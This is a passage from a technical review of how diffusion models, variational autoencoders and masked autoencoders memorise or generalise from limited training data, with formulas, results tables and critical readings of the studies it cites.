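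They tested this on artificial images for which theory gives the best denoiser, at least approximately. The first kind had smooth regions separated by smooth edges, for which wave patterns of this type are close to optimal. The best achievable error is proportional to σ^(2α/(α + 1)), where σ is the noise level and α measures how smooth the images are. For α = 4, halving the noise level cuts the error to about a third. Networks trained on 100,000 such images came close to the predicted rates.

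The result was less favourable for images of a single disk, whose structure the network did not learn exactly even from 100,000 samples. The disks varied in horizontal and vertical position, size, brightness and background brightness, so the intrinsic dimension r was 5. At low noise, the best denoiser keeps only the five directions in which the image can change, with an error of 5σ². The trained network found those five directions but also kept wave patterns along the edge of the disk and in the background. The number of extra patterns grew as the noise fell.

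In another test, the researchers shuffled the pixels of every face in the same way. This doesn't change the best possible error, because a denoiser could unshuffle the pixels, remove the noise and shuffle them again. It wouldn't affect a linear autoencoder either. But the convolutional network did much worse than on ordinary faces, which is good evidence that its success with photographs depends on a match between the architecture and the data.

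The account does not predict how many training images two networks need before their outputs agree. Kadkhodaie and colleagues also do not formally define the wave patterns that the networks favour. They suggest that the convolutions produce the waves and that the ReLUs let the waves adapt to the image.

### An exact theory for two linear generators

Maillard and Goldt calculated how much data two linear generators need for their outputs to agree. Their data are Gaussian, with variance 1 in every direction except a main direction u, where the variance is 1 + β and β is called the signal strength. Each model estimates the covariance matrix from n samples and generates a new sample by multiplying a random Gaussian vector z by the square root of that estimate. The two models are fitted to separate sets of samples but receive the same z, as the two face denoisers received the same noise.

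Three quantities, each between 0 and 1, describe the result:

- m is the overlap between a generated sample and the most similar training sample.
- q is the overlap between the outputs of the two models for the same z.
- Q is the overlap between the directions in which the two models have the most variance.

When n is well below d, m is about √(2 ln n / n), the formula from the first section. This gives 0.36 for 63 samples. For 1,000 samples in 1,000 dimensions it gives 0.12, which is about the best match expected by chance among 1,000 unrelated vectors. How fast m falls from 1 depends only on n.

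The agreement q depends on the eigenvalues of the estimated covariance matrix. Nearly all the true eigenvalues are 1. The nonzero estimates spread out between (1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))², and if n is below d, a share 1 − n/d of the estimates are zero. Their average stays at 1. The formula is

q = (average of √λ over the estimated eigenvalues λ)².

The average of the eigenvalues' square roots gets smaller as the eigenvalues spread out. For example, if half of them were 0 and half were 2, the average root would be 0.71 and q would be 0.5. The actual eigenvalues follow the Marchenko–Pastur law, which makes q close to n/d when n is much smaller than d, 0.72 when n = d, and about 1 − d/(4n) when n is several times d.

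The recovery of the main direction follows a different formula. Below n = d/β², Q is zero. Above it,

Q = (β²n − d) / (β(d + βn)).

With d = 1,000, the threshold is 62.5 samples for β = 4 and 4,000 samples for β = 0.5. The table gives both overlaps for this dimension.

| Samples n | Agreement q | Q for β = 4 | Q for β = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 63 | 0.06 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 250 | 0.23 | 0.38 | 0 |
| 1,000 | 0.72 | 0.75 | 0 |
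| 4,000 | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0 |
| 10,000 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| 40,000 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.86 |

These formulas are exact only in the limit of large n and d, so at d = 1,000 the threshold would be slightly blurred. A strong main direction emerges before the two models agree, and a weak one emerges long afterwards.

### Why the models can agree without the main direction

At 4,000 samples and β = 0.5, the two models produce almost the same outputs although their top directions are unrelated. This is possible because the main direction accounts for 1.5 of a total variance of 1,000.5, or 0.15%.

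Both models correctly assign a variance of about 1.5 to the direction u. But with 4,000 samples in 1,000 dimensions, chance alone creates directions with an apparent variance of up to 2.25. Each model's top direction is one of these chance directions, and it differs between the two models. A linear autoencoder with a code of width 1, trained on these 4,000 samples, would also keep a chance direction, and its code would contain almost no information about u.

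High agreement can even come from learning very little. Maillard and Goldt also allow for regularisation, which adds a constant s to every eigenvalue and changes the formula to

q = (average of √(λ + s))² / (1 + s).

With s = 1, two models, each trained on only 63 samples, have q = 0.71, compared with 0.06 without regularisation. As s grows, both models come closer to returning a rescaled copy of z, and two models that return z agree perfectly. In this theory, q is informative only if we also know how strongly the models were biased towards a common answer before training. The same caution applies to the face denoisers, because their architecture favours particular patterns.

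Maillard and Goldt relate the two overlaps to two distances between the learned distribution and the true one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which compares whole distributions, is small when q is close to 1. Per dimension, it is at least −½ ln q, or 0.033 at 4,000 samples without regularisation. The maximum-sliced distance compares the distributions only along the direction in which they differ most. As Q approaches 1, this distance shrinks roughly as ½√(β(1 + β)(1 − Q)). This relation requires β to be at least 1 + √(d/n), so it never holds for β = 0.5, where the largest errors are in the accidental directions rather than the main one.

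### Photographs and generated faces

In photographs, coarse patterns have far more variance than fine ones, and the variance falls roughly as a power law. When Maillard and Goldt fitted linear models to separate sets of CelebA faces, the directions with the most variance therefore agreed after very few samples, and Q rose smoothly with no threshold. They argue that this is due to the decline in variance rather than the structure that makes parts of an image vary together.

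To separate the two, they converted each picture into Fourier coefficients, which give the strength and position of waves of different sizes. They rescaled every coefficient to the same variance and compared the top directions of the two sets' correlation matrices. This rescaled overlap stayed low at first and then rose sharply, both for faces and patches of ImageNet photographs. As a control, they shifted the waves in each picture at random, which destroys the correlations between waves but preserves their strengths. The rescaled overlap then stayed near zero, while q and Q did not change.

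They also trained diffusion models on separate sets of faces and reanalysed the faces that Kadkhodaie and colleagues had generated. In both cases the rescaled overlap rose sharply with n, and the ordinary Q was again uninformative. This supports the distinction between agreement and recovery in real denoisers, even though these are nonlinear and receive noise levels and images that the theory does not cover.

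The overlap is limited evidence because it depends on the chosen basis and compares two models with each other, since nobody knows the true main direction of photographs. For photographs, Maillard and Goldt also measure n relative to the image's width, which is 64 for a 64 × 64 image, whereas the threshold in the simple theory grows with the full dimension, here 4,096. The numbers in the table above therefore shouldn't be applied to photographs.

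### The time at which copying begins

Whether a denoiser copies its training images also depends on when training stops. Bonnaire and colleagues trained U-Nets on 128 to 32,768 greyscale CelebA faces of 32 × 32 pixels. At 40 points during training, they generated 10,000 faces and counted copies using the same nearest-neighbour criterion as Buchanan and colleagues.

Training had two characteristic times. For a network with 4 million weights, picture quality stopped improving after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the training set. The network began to generate copies of training images after about 300 steps per training image, or roughly 300,000 steps for 1,024 images and 10 million for 32,768. With 1,024 images, none of the generated faces was a copy after 190,000 steps, but 47% were after 1.62 million.

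By this rule, the two times coincide at about 330 images. Only larger training sets leave a period in which the pictures are good and the copies have not yet appeared, and that period grows in proportion to n.

Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying starts later on larger datasets even when networks have processed each image the same number of times. They trained networks on 128 to 512 images, using the whole set at every step, and the delay grew in proportion to n. They saw the same pattern with Adam on artificial data from two Gaussian clusters, although both times came much earlier than with plain gradient descent.

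The test loss started to rise before the first copies appeared. A network evidently has to fit its training images fairly closely before it reproduces them, so a rising test loss can be an early warning of copying.

Doubling the width of the network roughly halved both times. Training therefore has to stop earlier for a wider network, but the smallest training set with a safe stopping point stays about the same. Bonnaire and colleagues checked this for networks with 1 to 16 million weights.

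A simplified model explains the dependence on n. Like Urfin and colleagues' model, it has a hidden layer of p units with fixed random weights. As in the linear autoencoder, the time needed to learn a direction is inversely proportional to the corresponding eigenvalue. When p is much larger than n, and n is much larger than d, the eigenvalues form two separate groups. Those for the broad shape of the distribution are of order p/d and do not depend on n. Those for the details that distinguish individual samples are of order p/n. Learning the individual samples therefore takes longer by a factor of about n/d.

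Even without early stopping, memorisation never begins if the training set is above a size that depends on the network, because the network can't represent the empirical denoiser. In the simplified model, this threshold is about n = p.

This limit probably also affected the face experiment on separate sets. Kadkhodaie and colleagues trained every network for 1,000 passes through its data in batches of 512, or about two steps per image for both 1,000 and 100,000 images. If the number of steps before copying begins were strictly proportional to n, both networks would have been equally far from that point. But the network trained on 1,000 images produced distorted copies, while the one trained on 100,000 did not. The two studies used different training settings, so this comparison is only suggestive, but it fits the earlier count of weights and pixels.

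### Repeated images that match no training image

In the transition from copying to generalising, diffusion models can repeatedly produce the same new image. *Memorization to Generalization* (Pham, Raya and colleagues, 2025) connected diffusion models with associative memories, networks that store patterns as attractors and recall them from damaged versions. An associative memory that holds too many patterns develops spurious states, attractors that match none of the stored patterns. Bao Pham's 2026 doctoral thesis, *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models*, describes such states in diffusion models more fully.

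The training samples from the first section, −1 and 1, show how a spurious state can arise. At σ = 0.5, their empirical denoiser, tanh(x/σ²), has an attractor near each sample. At any σ above 1, applying the denoiser repeatedly leads instead to 0, the samples' average, which is not a training sample. But a diffusion model finishes at noise levels near zero, so spurious images in trained models probably arise because the network has not fitted the empirical denoiser exactly.

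To find them, Pham trained diffusion models on four datasets, with 38 training set sizes for each, and generated four times as many images as there were training images. An image counted as

- memorised if it was very close to a training image,
- spurious if it was close to another generated image but to no training image,
- generalised if it was close to neither.

The reasoning is that a model that produces the same image several times must have an attractor at that image. One spurious image was a shirt with a single sleeve. The training set contained many shirts with two sleeves or none, but not this image.

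The table gives the range of training set sizes over which generalised images replaced memorised ones.

| Dataset | Memorised share starts to fall | Memorised share levels off |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 4,000 images | 32,000 images |
| Fashion-MNIST | 4,000 images | 16,000 images |
| CIFAR-10 | 2,000 images | 16,000 images |
| Churches | 2,000 images | 16,000 images |

The share of spurious images was small and peaked within this range, at about 4,900 training images for churches and 7,700 for Fashion-MNIST. On CIFAR-10 and churches, Pham also compared U-Nets whose first layer had 64, 96 or 128 channels. In wider networks, both the peak in spurious images and the fall in memorisation occurred at larger training set sizes.

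The thesis attributes the effect of width to storage capacity, but training time could also explain it. Under Bonnaire and colleagues' rule, a network twice as wide starts to copy in half as many steps, so after a fixed number of steps it would have memorised training sets up to twice as large. Pham did not study the effect of training time, so the results do not separate the two explanations.

Measurements of the basins of attraction support the three categories. Pham added noise to generated images and found the highest noise level from which the model still returned to the same image. Memorised images tolerated the most noise, spurious images tolerated less, and generalised images had almost no basin. As the training set grew, the basins of memorised images shrank towards the size of spurious images' basins.

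A two-dimensional example shows the same stages more directly. The training points lay on a circle, so the intrinsic dimension was 1. With two points, the model generated copies of them. With nine, it also formed attractors away from the training points. With 1,000, it generated points all around the circle, with no preferred positions.

There is stronger evidence that spurious images exist than there is for their exact share. An attractor that the model reaches only once would count as a generalised image, and generating more images will reveal more repeats. Doubling the number of generated images did reveal more spurious ones near the peak. Pham also chose the distance thresholds by hand for each training set size, after inspecting the pictures.

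Another possible test is how sharply the model pulls nearby images towards a generated one. On MNIST and churches, this pull differed between the three categories at many training set sizes, but on CIFAR-10 the categories overlapped heavily. Pham also found a few images from Stable Diffusion that behaved like spurious states. The model generated similar pictures from four different starting noises, and these pictures differed from the training image in details such as the pattern of a rug. The examples were hand-picked, so they show that such images can occur in a large model but not how common they are.

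## Variational autoencoders trained on limited data

Like the diffusion models of the previous section, a variational autoencoder can generate images, but it also has a compact code. Its loss includes a penalty that grows with the information the code holds about each sample. This makes it harder to store samples in the code, but the decoder's weights can still store them.

### The two terms of the loss

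For an input x, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a variance s² for each code dimension. Training draws a random code z from this Gaussian, q(z|x), and the decoder turns z into a probability distribution over inputs, p(x|z). The loss for x is

E[−log p(x|z)] + β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)),

where E is the average over random codes. The first term is the reconstruction error. If the decoder's distribution is a Gaussian with variance 1, this term is half the squared error plus a constant. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the encoder's distribution and a fixed standard Gaussian, p(z). Its weight β is normally 1. (In the previous section, β stood for signal strength.)

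For one code dimension, the divergence is

½(μ² + s² − 1 − ln s²).

The penalty is zero when μ = 0 and s = 1, in which case the code is pure noise. Precise codes have a higher penalty, such as 3.8 nats (5.5 bits) when μ = 2 and s = 0.1.

The divergence, averaged over the training set, is an upper limit on how much information a code carries about which sample produced it. Telling 1,000 samples apart without error takes ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats, so if the average is lower, some samples must have overlapping codes. But the nats required grow only with the logarithm of the number of samples, and 60,000 samples need 11. The divergence penalty therefore doesn't rule out the extreme autoencoder from the first section, which gives each sample a number and stores the rest in the decoder.

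With β = 1, the negative loss is a lower bound on log p(x), the log probability the model assigns to x. The bound is exact only if the encoder's distribution matches the one the decoder implies for x. Either the encoder or the decoder can therefore cause a poor bound on new data.

### Posterior collapse

If the penalty is too strong, the encoder outputs the same standard Gaussian for every input. This failure, called posterior collapse, makes the code useless for any task. In *High-dimensional Asymptotics of VAEs*, Ichikawa and Hukushima (2023) calculated when it happens in a linear variational autoencoder with a one-dimensional code. Their data have noise of variance η in every direction and extra variance ρ along one main direction. They used the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, but simulations in 5,000 dimensions closely matched their results.

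The rate R is the average divergence, and the distortion D is the average reconstruction loss. With unlimited data and β below ρ + η,

R = ½ ln((ρ + η)/β) and D = β/2.

A collapsed code has R = 0 and D = (ρ + η)/2. Dividing the total loss D + βR by β/2 and writing t for (ρ + η)/β gives 1 + ln t for the informative code and t for the collapsed code. The informative code has the lower loss for every t above 1, and the two losses are equal at t = 1. Collapse therefore begins at β = ρ + η, which is 2 when signal and noise both have variance 1.

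Above this threshold, collecting more data doesn't help. Ichikawa and Hukushima describe the collapse as inevitable regardless of dataset size, but for finite training sets it also depends on weight decay. With weight decay, the network needs more samples to begin recovering the signal when β is larger. Without it, a small training set can delay the collapse, because chance inflates the training variance along the leading direction. For ρ = η = 1 and n = 4d, that variance is about 2.5 according to random matrix theory, so a code should survive at β = 2.2 and collapse only as n grows. This fits Ichikawa and Hukushima's results without weight decay, where the decoder's overlap with the signal fades gradually for β of 2 or more.

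The best penalty also depends on n. With unlimited data, the error in the signal that the decoder has learned is

(√ρ − √(ρ + η − β))²,

which is zero at β = η. For ρ = η = 1, the best value is therefore 1, but for training sets between d and about 2.6d samples, β = 1.5 gave a lower error. With a weak penalty and little weight decay, the error peaked at n = d, as in the linear denoisers with double descent. Small datasets therefore call for a stronger penalty, although with weight decay they also collapse more easily.

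Combining the formulas for R and D gives the rate-distortion curve R = ½ ln((ρ + η)/2D), which is the theoretical limit for compressing Gaussian data. Networks trained on smaller datasets do worse than this limit, mainly at high rates and low distortions, so a small training set may be enough to learn a crude code but not a detailed one.

Nonlinear networks trained on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST behaved similarly. As the training set grew, collapse occurred at a larger β, and the best β fell towards the estimated noise level. Ichikawa and Hukushima judged these networks by comparing 750 generated images with real ones. The results support the general pattern, but the experiment didn't test the codes on another task.

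### Which samples the model memorises

The leave-one-out score from the first section measures how much the log probability of a sample rises when the training set includes it. Suppose a training set has ten samples on the number line, nine at −0.4, −0.3, …, 0.4 and one at 5. A simple density model places a Gaussian of standard deviation 0.5 on each sample and averages them. Its density at 5 is 0.08 with the outlier in the training set and about 4 × 10⁻²⁰ without it, which gives a score of 42, so the model memorises the outlier. It generalises near zero, where the other nine samples score between 0.03 and 0.07 because their neighbours keep the density high when any one of them is missing.

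Computing the exact score for a neural network would mean retraining it for every sample. To avoid this, van den Burg and Williams split the training set into ten parts, trained on nine of them at a time, and repeated this for ten random splits. Each sample was therefore used to train 90 models and held out from the other ten. A sample's estimated score is the log of its average probability under the 90 models minus the log of its average probability under the ten.

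This estimate tends to be somewhat too high. Leaving out a sample also removes a tenth of the others, possibly including its closest neighbours. An average of probabilities also depends mostly on the highest one, which is usually higher among 90 models than among ten. If a sample's log probability varied between runs with a standard deviation of 10, this effect alone would give a score of about 7. An error of that size matters little for the largest scores reported.

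On CIFAR-10, the scores ranged from about −180 to 900, with a median of 97. Some of the highest-scoring pictures look odd, but others look ordinary. High-scoring samples were not always outliers under the model, either. Among 162,770 CelebA faces, unlikely images were more often memorised, yet more than half of the top-scoring 5% had log probabilities within the central 90% of the range. These datasets are large, so "few samples" here refers to a sparse region of the data rather than the whole training set.

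On MNIST, a network trained with a low learning rate had no gap between training and test loss, but its highest memorisation score was still about 80. The digit with that score had a log probability of −178 when left out of training and −97 when included, and −97 is about average for its class. With a higher learning rate, large scores appeared before any gap did, so early stopping would not have prevented them.

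Van den Burg and Williams distinguish memorisation from overfitting, but the two are closely related, since the average of their memorisation score is nearly the same as the usual gap between training and held-out log probability. The score's main advantage is that it shows which samples contribute to the gap, including a few whose large contributions an average would hide.

The score also measures something different from how close generated images are to the training images. Closeness was measured by dividing each CelebA training image's distance to the nearest validation image by its distance to the nearest generated image. A ratio above 1 suggests copying, but the ratio did not correlate strongly with the score. The ratio is also noisy, because it depends on which images the model happens to generate.

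They suggest two ways to limit memorisation:

- Differentially private training limits how much any one sample can change the model, and a privacy guarantee of ε keeps every score at or below ε.
- A broad, low-probability component in the model can account for outliers. In the number-line example, giving 1% of the weight to a Gaussian of standard deviation 10 centred on zero cuts the outlier's score from 42 to 5.4.

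### Overfitting in the encoder

The encoder tends to overfit more than the decoder, possibly because it receives the same n inputs on every pass through the training set, while the decoder receives a fresh random code each time. *Inference Suboptimality in Variational Autoencoders* (2018) found that the encoder overfitted more in every model it tested on 50,000 Fashion-MNIST images, although larger decoders also overfitted more than smaller ones.

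Zhang, Hayes and Barber (2022), in *Generalization Gap in Amortized Inference*, separated overfitting in the encoder from overfitting in the decoder. They trained a variational autoencoder on black-and-white MNIST digits for 1,000 epochs, saving it every 100, and the test loss rose during training. They then froze each saved decoder and retrained its encoder on the test images. With the retrained encoders, the test loss hardly rose, so most of the overfitting was in the original encoder.

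Training the encoder on test images doesn't favour the decoder here, though training on test images would normally invalidate a test. The frozen decoder already determines log p(x), and the loss gives a lower bound on it, so a better encoder can only bring the bound closer to the true value.

The result also makes the leave-one-out scores harder to interpret. Researchers usually estimate log p(x) by drawing codes from the encoder and reweighting them. Zhang and colleagues found that a better encoder improved such estimates for test images. If van den Burg and Williams drew their codes this way, an overfitted encoder would have lowered the estimates for held-out samples and so inflated the scores.

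As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues froze the decoder and trained the encoder on an equal mix of training images and images generated by the model. The table compares this with adding noise to the encoder's inputs, using the best noise level they tried. The numbers are test losses in bits per dimension, so lower is better.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Noisy inputs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|---|
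| Black-and-white MNIST | 0.200 | 0.191 | 0.187 |
| Greyscale MNIST | 1.543 | 1.515 | 1.513 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.592 | 4.591 | 4.572 |

The gains are small but consistent. The method depends on a good decoder. Using it from the start of training on greyscale MNIST gave worse results than ordinary training, probably because the early decoder could not yet generate valid digits.

### Training on samples from a diffusion model

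Xiao, Zenn and Bamler (2023), in *A Note on Generalization in Variational Autoencoders*, used a better generator, a diffusion model trained on the original training set. They then trained a variational autoencoder only on the diffusion model's samples. The table gives their results on CIFAR-10. The encoder's shortfall is how much the bound on test images improves when one optimises each image's code distribution directly. The last column gives the accuracy of logistic regression on the codes, with its standard deviation over three runs.

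| Training data | Gap between training and test bounds | Encoder's shortfall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original images | 842 | 836 | 37.0 ± 1.8% |
| Originals with general-purpose distortions | 228 | 390 | 35.9 ± 0.4% |
| Originals with distortions tuned to the dataset | 94 | 328 | 36.1 ± 1.4% |
| Diffusion samples | 5 | 289 | 38.3 ± 1.8% |

The fall from 842 to 5 overstates the benefit. The last network was not trained directly on the original training images, so they were almost like test images for it, and the gap should be small unless the diffusion model had copied them. This network also had the best bound on the test images, which is better evidence of the benefit. It outperformed Zhang and colleagues' method on those images too.

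Removing the gap hardly changed how useful the codes were. Classification accuracy rose by 1.3 percentage points, less than the standard deviation, and three other classifiers gave similarly small differences. On corrupted versions of the test images, codes from the network trained on diffusion samples did better on average than those from ordinary training, while codes from the networks trained on distorted images did worse.

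Training on about ten times as many diffusion samples as original images gave nearly the full benefit. With only as many samples as originals, the result matched ordinary training, so the benefit came from having more distinct images.

Xiao and colleagues also trained diffusion models on parts of CIFAR-10. A variational autoencoder trained on samples from a diffusion model that used 15,000 images performed as well on test data as one trained on all 50,000 original images. The diffusion model's only sources of information about the data are its training set and its built-in biases, and those biases evidently suit photographs. The smallest subset contained 5,000 images. With a few hundred, a diffusion model trained for long enough would mostly copy its training images, and training the autoencoder on its samples should no longer help.

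Widening the code steadily improved the test bound up to 16 times the original number of channels, after which the bound levelled off. When the code was narrow, widening the other layers at first improved the bound and then worsened it. Xiao and colleagues obtained a double descent curve only by widening the other layers, then the code, then the other layers again, and plotting the result against the total number of parameters.

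### Codes from small biomedical datasets

Biomedical researchers often have far fewer samples than these image datasets contain. *Understanding heterogeneity in psychiatric disorders* tested the effect directly with artificial brain images, whose true sources of variation are known. It used a variational autoencoder with separate codes for variation specific to patients and variation shared by everyone, and measured how well each code correlated with the true variation in 1,000 new images.

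| Reduction in training set | Fall in correlation, patient-specific code | Fall in correlation, shared code |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 to 500 brains | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 500 to 200 brains | 0.09 | 0.03 |

The patient-specific code degraded more, perhaps because only half of the training brains belonged to patients, which left 100 examples of the disorder in the smallest set. The number of training examples needed would probably differ for real scans, where the effect of a disorder may be weaker or more varied.

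Variational autoencoders can still compare well with other methods on small datasets. *When Does Deep Representation Learning Help Single-Cell Clustering?* (2026) used codes to group cells in ten real datasets of gene activity. Variational autoencoders did best on the smallest datasets, while plain deep autoencoders did best on some mid-sized ones. No method was reliably better overall after correction for multiple comparisons, and the learning rate and code width accounted for most of the variation in results. The advantage of variational autoencoders on small datasets is therefore only suggestive.

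Shrinking an autoencoder's code does not necessarily make it generalise better. In *Generative Latent Representations of 3D Brain MRI for Multi-Task Downstream Analysis* (2026), as the code shrank, reconstructions stayed stable for scans from the training source but got worse for scans from another source. The decline was steepest for people with Down syndrome, whose scans were not in the training set.

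A method that learns less from the data may generalise better on very small datasets. *CLaRe* (2025) reduced a glaucoma dataset to 38 samples and found that principal component analysis no longer generalised, although its training loss looked satisfactory. A wavelet transform, whose patterns are fixed in advance, was much less affected. The test measured only reconstruction.

Labels can make a code learned from a small dataset look better than it is. *XOmiVAE-Inspired Transcriptomic Analysis of Chronic Pruritus of Unknown Origin* jointly trained a variational autoencoder and a classifier on its code, using 20,595 genes measured in 12 skin samples. The paper warns that predictive scores are prone to overfitting in such small groups. With that many genes, a network can easily find a combination that separates 12 samples, so clear groups in the code are weak evidence of a biological difference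 unless they also appear in new patients.

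## Masked autoencoders and transfer to other tasks

A masked autoencoder hides part of each input from its encoder, rather than limiting the information in the code as a variational autoencoder does. Copying the visible part does not reduce its loss, but the network can still memorise by recognising a training image from that part and reproducing the rest. One research group argues that memorisation makes the encoder better at other tasks, such as classification.

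### Hiding three quarters of the image

In *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (2021), He, Chen and colleagues divide each image into 196 square patches and hide 75% of them at random. The encoder is a vision transformer, a network that uses attention to relate patches to one another. It processes only the 49 visible patches. A smaller decoder receives the codes for these patches, plus a placeholder for each hidden patch, and predicts the missing pixels. The loss measures error only on the hidden patches. After training, the researchers discard the decoder and give the encoder whole images.

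Hiding most of the image matters because neighbouring patches are similar, and a network could fill a small gap by extending nearby lines and textures. On ImageNet, linear probe accuracy rose from 54.6% at the lowest masking ratio to 73.5% when 75% of patches were masked. Fine-tuned accuracy depended much less on the ratio and reached 84.9%, compared with 82.5% for the same network trained on labels alone.

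The decoder's depth also affects the code, even though the decoder is discarded after pretraining. With one decoder layer instead of eight, linear probe accuracy fell from 73.5% to 65.5%, while fine-tuned accuracy hardly changed. Kaiming He and colleagues explain that the last layers of an autoencoder specialise in reconstruction. If the decoder is too shallow, the encoder's last layers do some of the reconstruction. Fine-tuning can adapt those layers to recognition, but a linear probe leaves them unchanged.

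### Noise that other pixels cannot predict

Masking can also correct the bias toward high-variance features that Balestriero and LeCun found in ordinary autoencoders. Suppose an image has three pixels. The first two are always equal and have variance 1, and the third varies independently with variance 10. A linear autoencoder with a code of width 1 keeps the third pixel, which accounts for 10 of the total variance of 12. A masked autoencoder keeps the shared value of the first two, because it can predict each of them from the other but can't predict the third from either.

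In *The Hidden Advantage of Mask Resampling*, Medina Moreira, Bardone and Zdeborová (2026) study data with one shared direction and a different amount of noise in each coordinate. They prove that a masked linear autoencoder partly recovers the shared direction once the number of samples n exceeds a fixed multiple of the dimension d. They also prove that, for suitable noise distributions, an unmasked one recovers none of it at any fixed ratio of n to d. If the noise is equal in all coordinates, their calculations predict no advantage from masking. The theorem covers only linear networks with a code of width 1.

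### A memorisation score for encoders

The leave-one-out score for generative models compares probabilities, which an encoder does not output. Wang, Kaleem and colleagues (2024), in *Memorization in Self-Supervised Learning Improves Downstream Generalization*, instead compare how consistently two encoders treat different views of the same image. Their score, SSLMem, is

m(x) = E‖g(x′) − g(x″)‖ − E‖f(x′) − f(x″)‖,

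where x′ and x″ are random views of x, such as different crops or maskings. The training set of f contains x and that of g does not. E is an average over views and training runs. If g places the two views 0.8 apart and f places them 0.3 apart, the score is 0.5. If both place them 0.3 apart, it is 0, because f would have encoded the image just as consistently without training on it.

Wang and colleagues tested 5,000 images at once to avoid retraining for each one. On CIFAR-10, encoders f and g shared 40,000 training images, and each also had 5,000 of its own. Encoder g needed its own 5,000 because an encoder trained on 10% fewer images produced less consistent codes in general.

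They then divided the differences by their range, so halving every difference would leave the scaled scores unchanged. A higher average therefore need not mean that an encoder stores more. The baseline is also imperfect, because a masked autoencoder's average score on test images that neither encoder had seen should have been close to zero but was 0.10. That is about a third of the 0.31 average for images that only f had seen.

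The table compares masked autoencoders with DINO, a method that trains an encoder to give matching outputs for different views of an image. Both use vision transformers.

| Training set | Masked: score | Masked: probe accuracy | DINO: score | DINO: probe accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 0.307 | 67.4% | 0.334 | 76.1% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.311 | 68.5% | 0.356 | 82.3% |
| STL-10 (small photographs) | 0.284 | 62.1% | 0.321 | 73.9% |
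| ImageNet | 0.271 | 60.4% | 0.309 | 68.2% |

Wang and colleagues point out that higher scores go with higher accuracy. But DINO trains directly for the consistency that the score measures, and it may produce better codes for unrelated reasons. An older measure, déjà vu memorisation, ranks the two models in the opposite order. It tests whether the code of a background crop reveals which object was in the training image, and on CIFAR-10 it gives 27.4% for the masked autoencoder and 25.5% for DINO. The difference probably arises because masking trains the network to infer missing content from its surroundings.

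Unusual images tended to have the highest memorisation scores within a dataset. Scores kept rising long after accuracy had levelled off, so the later increase in memorisation brought no visible benefit.

### Removing the memorised images

Wang and colleagues tested whether memorised images matter for transfer by removing the highest-scoring ones, retraining the masked autoencoder, and comparing it with one trained after removing the same number of random images. On CIFAR-10 they started from 25,000 images and removed between 500 and 16,000. Removing memorised images lowered probe accuracy more than removing random ones, on CIFAR-10 and on two other datasets.

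The next table gives the results for a larger encoder trained on ImageNet photographs. The first three rows are linear probe accuracies. For the last two tasks, the researchers also fine-tuned the encoder.

| Task | Nothing removed | 10,000 memorised | 10,000 random | 20,000 memorised | 20,000 random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 68.2% | 64.3% | 66.8% | 58.9% | 62.9% |
| Food | 59.0% | 55.2% | 56.8% | 50.1% | 53.1% |
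| Flowers | 60.1% | 56.3% | 58.1% | 51.5% | 55.3% |
| Labelling each pixel (overlap score) | 45.4 | 44.8 | 45.1 | 43.8 | 44.4 |
| Estimating depth (error) | 0.289 | 0.295 | 0.292 | 0.311 | 0.302 |

The effect has the same direction in every comparison, including those on tasks unlike the original training, which is good evidence that high-scoring images contribute more than average ones. The individual scores are less certain because the CIFAR-10 removal experiment used two encoders with no training images in common. Wang and colleagues acknowledge elsewhere in the paper that such a split makes it harder to attribute differences to particular images.

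### Memorised or merely rare

The paper's title makes a stronger claim, that memorisation itself improves generalisation. The removal experiment does not establish this, because a high score also marks an image that has no close substitute. An image with many similar neighbours scores low, as with the leave-one-out score for generative models, and removing it does little harm because the neighbours carry the same information. An unusual photograph scores high and is hard to replace, whether or not memorising it improves generalisation.

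The paper's theoretical argument fits this reading. In that argument, training on an unusual image makes the encoder more consistent in the region around it, which helps a classifier with test images there. Most people would call this generalisation, because the encoder learns from one example and applies what it learned to new ones. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) makes a similar criticism of the leave-one-out score for classifiers on which SSLMem is based. Two near-duplicates can both have low scores even if the network has memorised them. That study instead measures how well a network can learn random labels, which nothing in the images predicts, and finds no correlation between the two measures.

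Wang and colleagues report three further experiments, none of which separates memorisation from rarity:

- They added a penalty that pushes the codes of different views apart. Scores and accuracy both fell. But the penalty acts on every image, and consistent codes help a classifier whether or not the encoder has stored anything.
- They used differentially private training. At the stricter of two settings, the score fell from 0.307 to 0.107 and accuracy from 69.4% to 33.7%. The noise that this method adds also interferes with learning common features, so some loss of accuracy was likely anyway.
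- They trained a different kind of encoder, SimCLR, on only the most memorised images. With 20,000 of 25,000 images, accuracy was 63.2%, against 63.3% for the full set. This suggests that the remaining fifth was redundant. With 12,000 it fell to 59.7%, and the table of results has no random subset for comparison.

Results from other kinds of encoder suggest that the content of a memorised sample matters more than whether it was memorised. *Captured by Captions* (Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues, 2025), from the same group, studied CLIP, which learns to match images with captions. Pairs with wrong captions had an average memorisation score of 0.586, compared with 0.440 for correct pairs, and removing the most memorised pairs improved generalisation. A masked autoencoder learns to reconstruct the image itself, so there are no captions to be wrong. This may be why memorised images look more useful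 for masked autoencoders.

*Data-Efficient Contrastive Self-supervised Learning* (2023) selects small training subsets for encoders that learn to match views of the same image and separate different images. Subsets of easy images, which are similar to many others, worked better than random subsets, while subsets of the images hardest for a supervised classifier worked much worse. This is compatible with the earlier result, because removing a rare image from a large set loses something unique, but a small set made only of rare images represents little of the data. The result for small subsets is probably more relevant to someone who can collect only a few hundred images.

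A better test would add a companion for each memorised image, such as another photograph of the same subject. The memorised image's score should then fall, because g would still be trained on the companion. If transfer stayed the same or improved, the benefit would come from the information in the image rather than from memorising it.

### Memorisation in layers and units

In a follow-up, *Localizing Memorization in SSL Vision Encoders*, Wang, Dziedzic and colleagues (2024) applied the score to each layer. For each image, they divided the difference between the two encoders' distances by the sum of those distances. For distances of 0.8 and 0.3, this gives 0.5/1.1, or about 0.45. The result no longer depends on the range of scores across the dataset.

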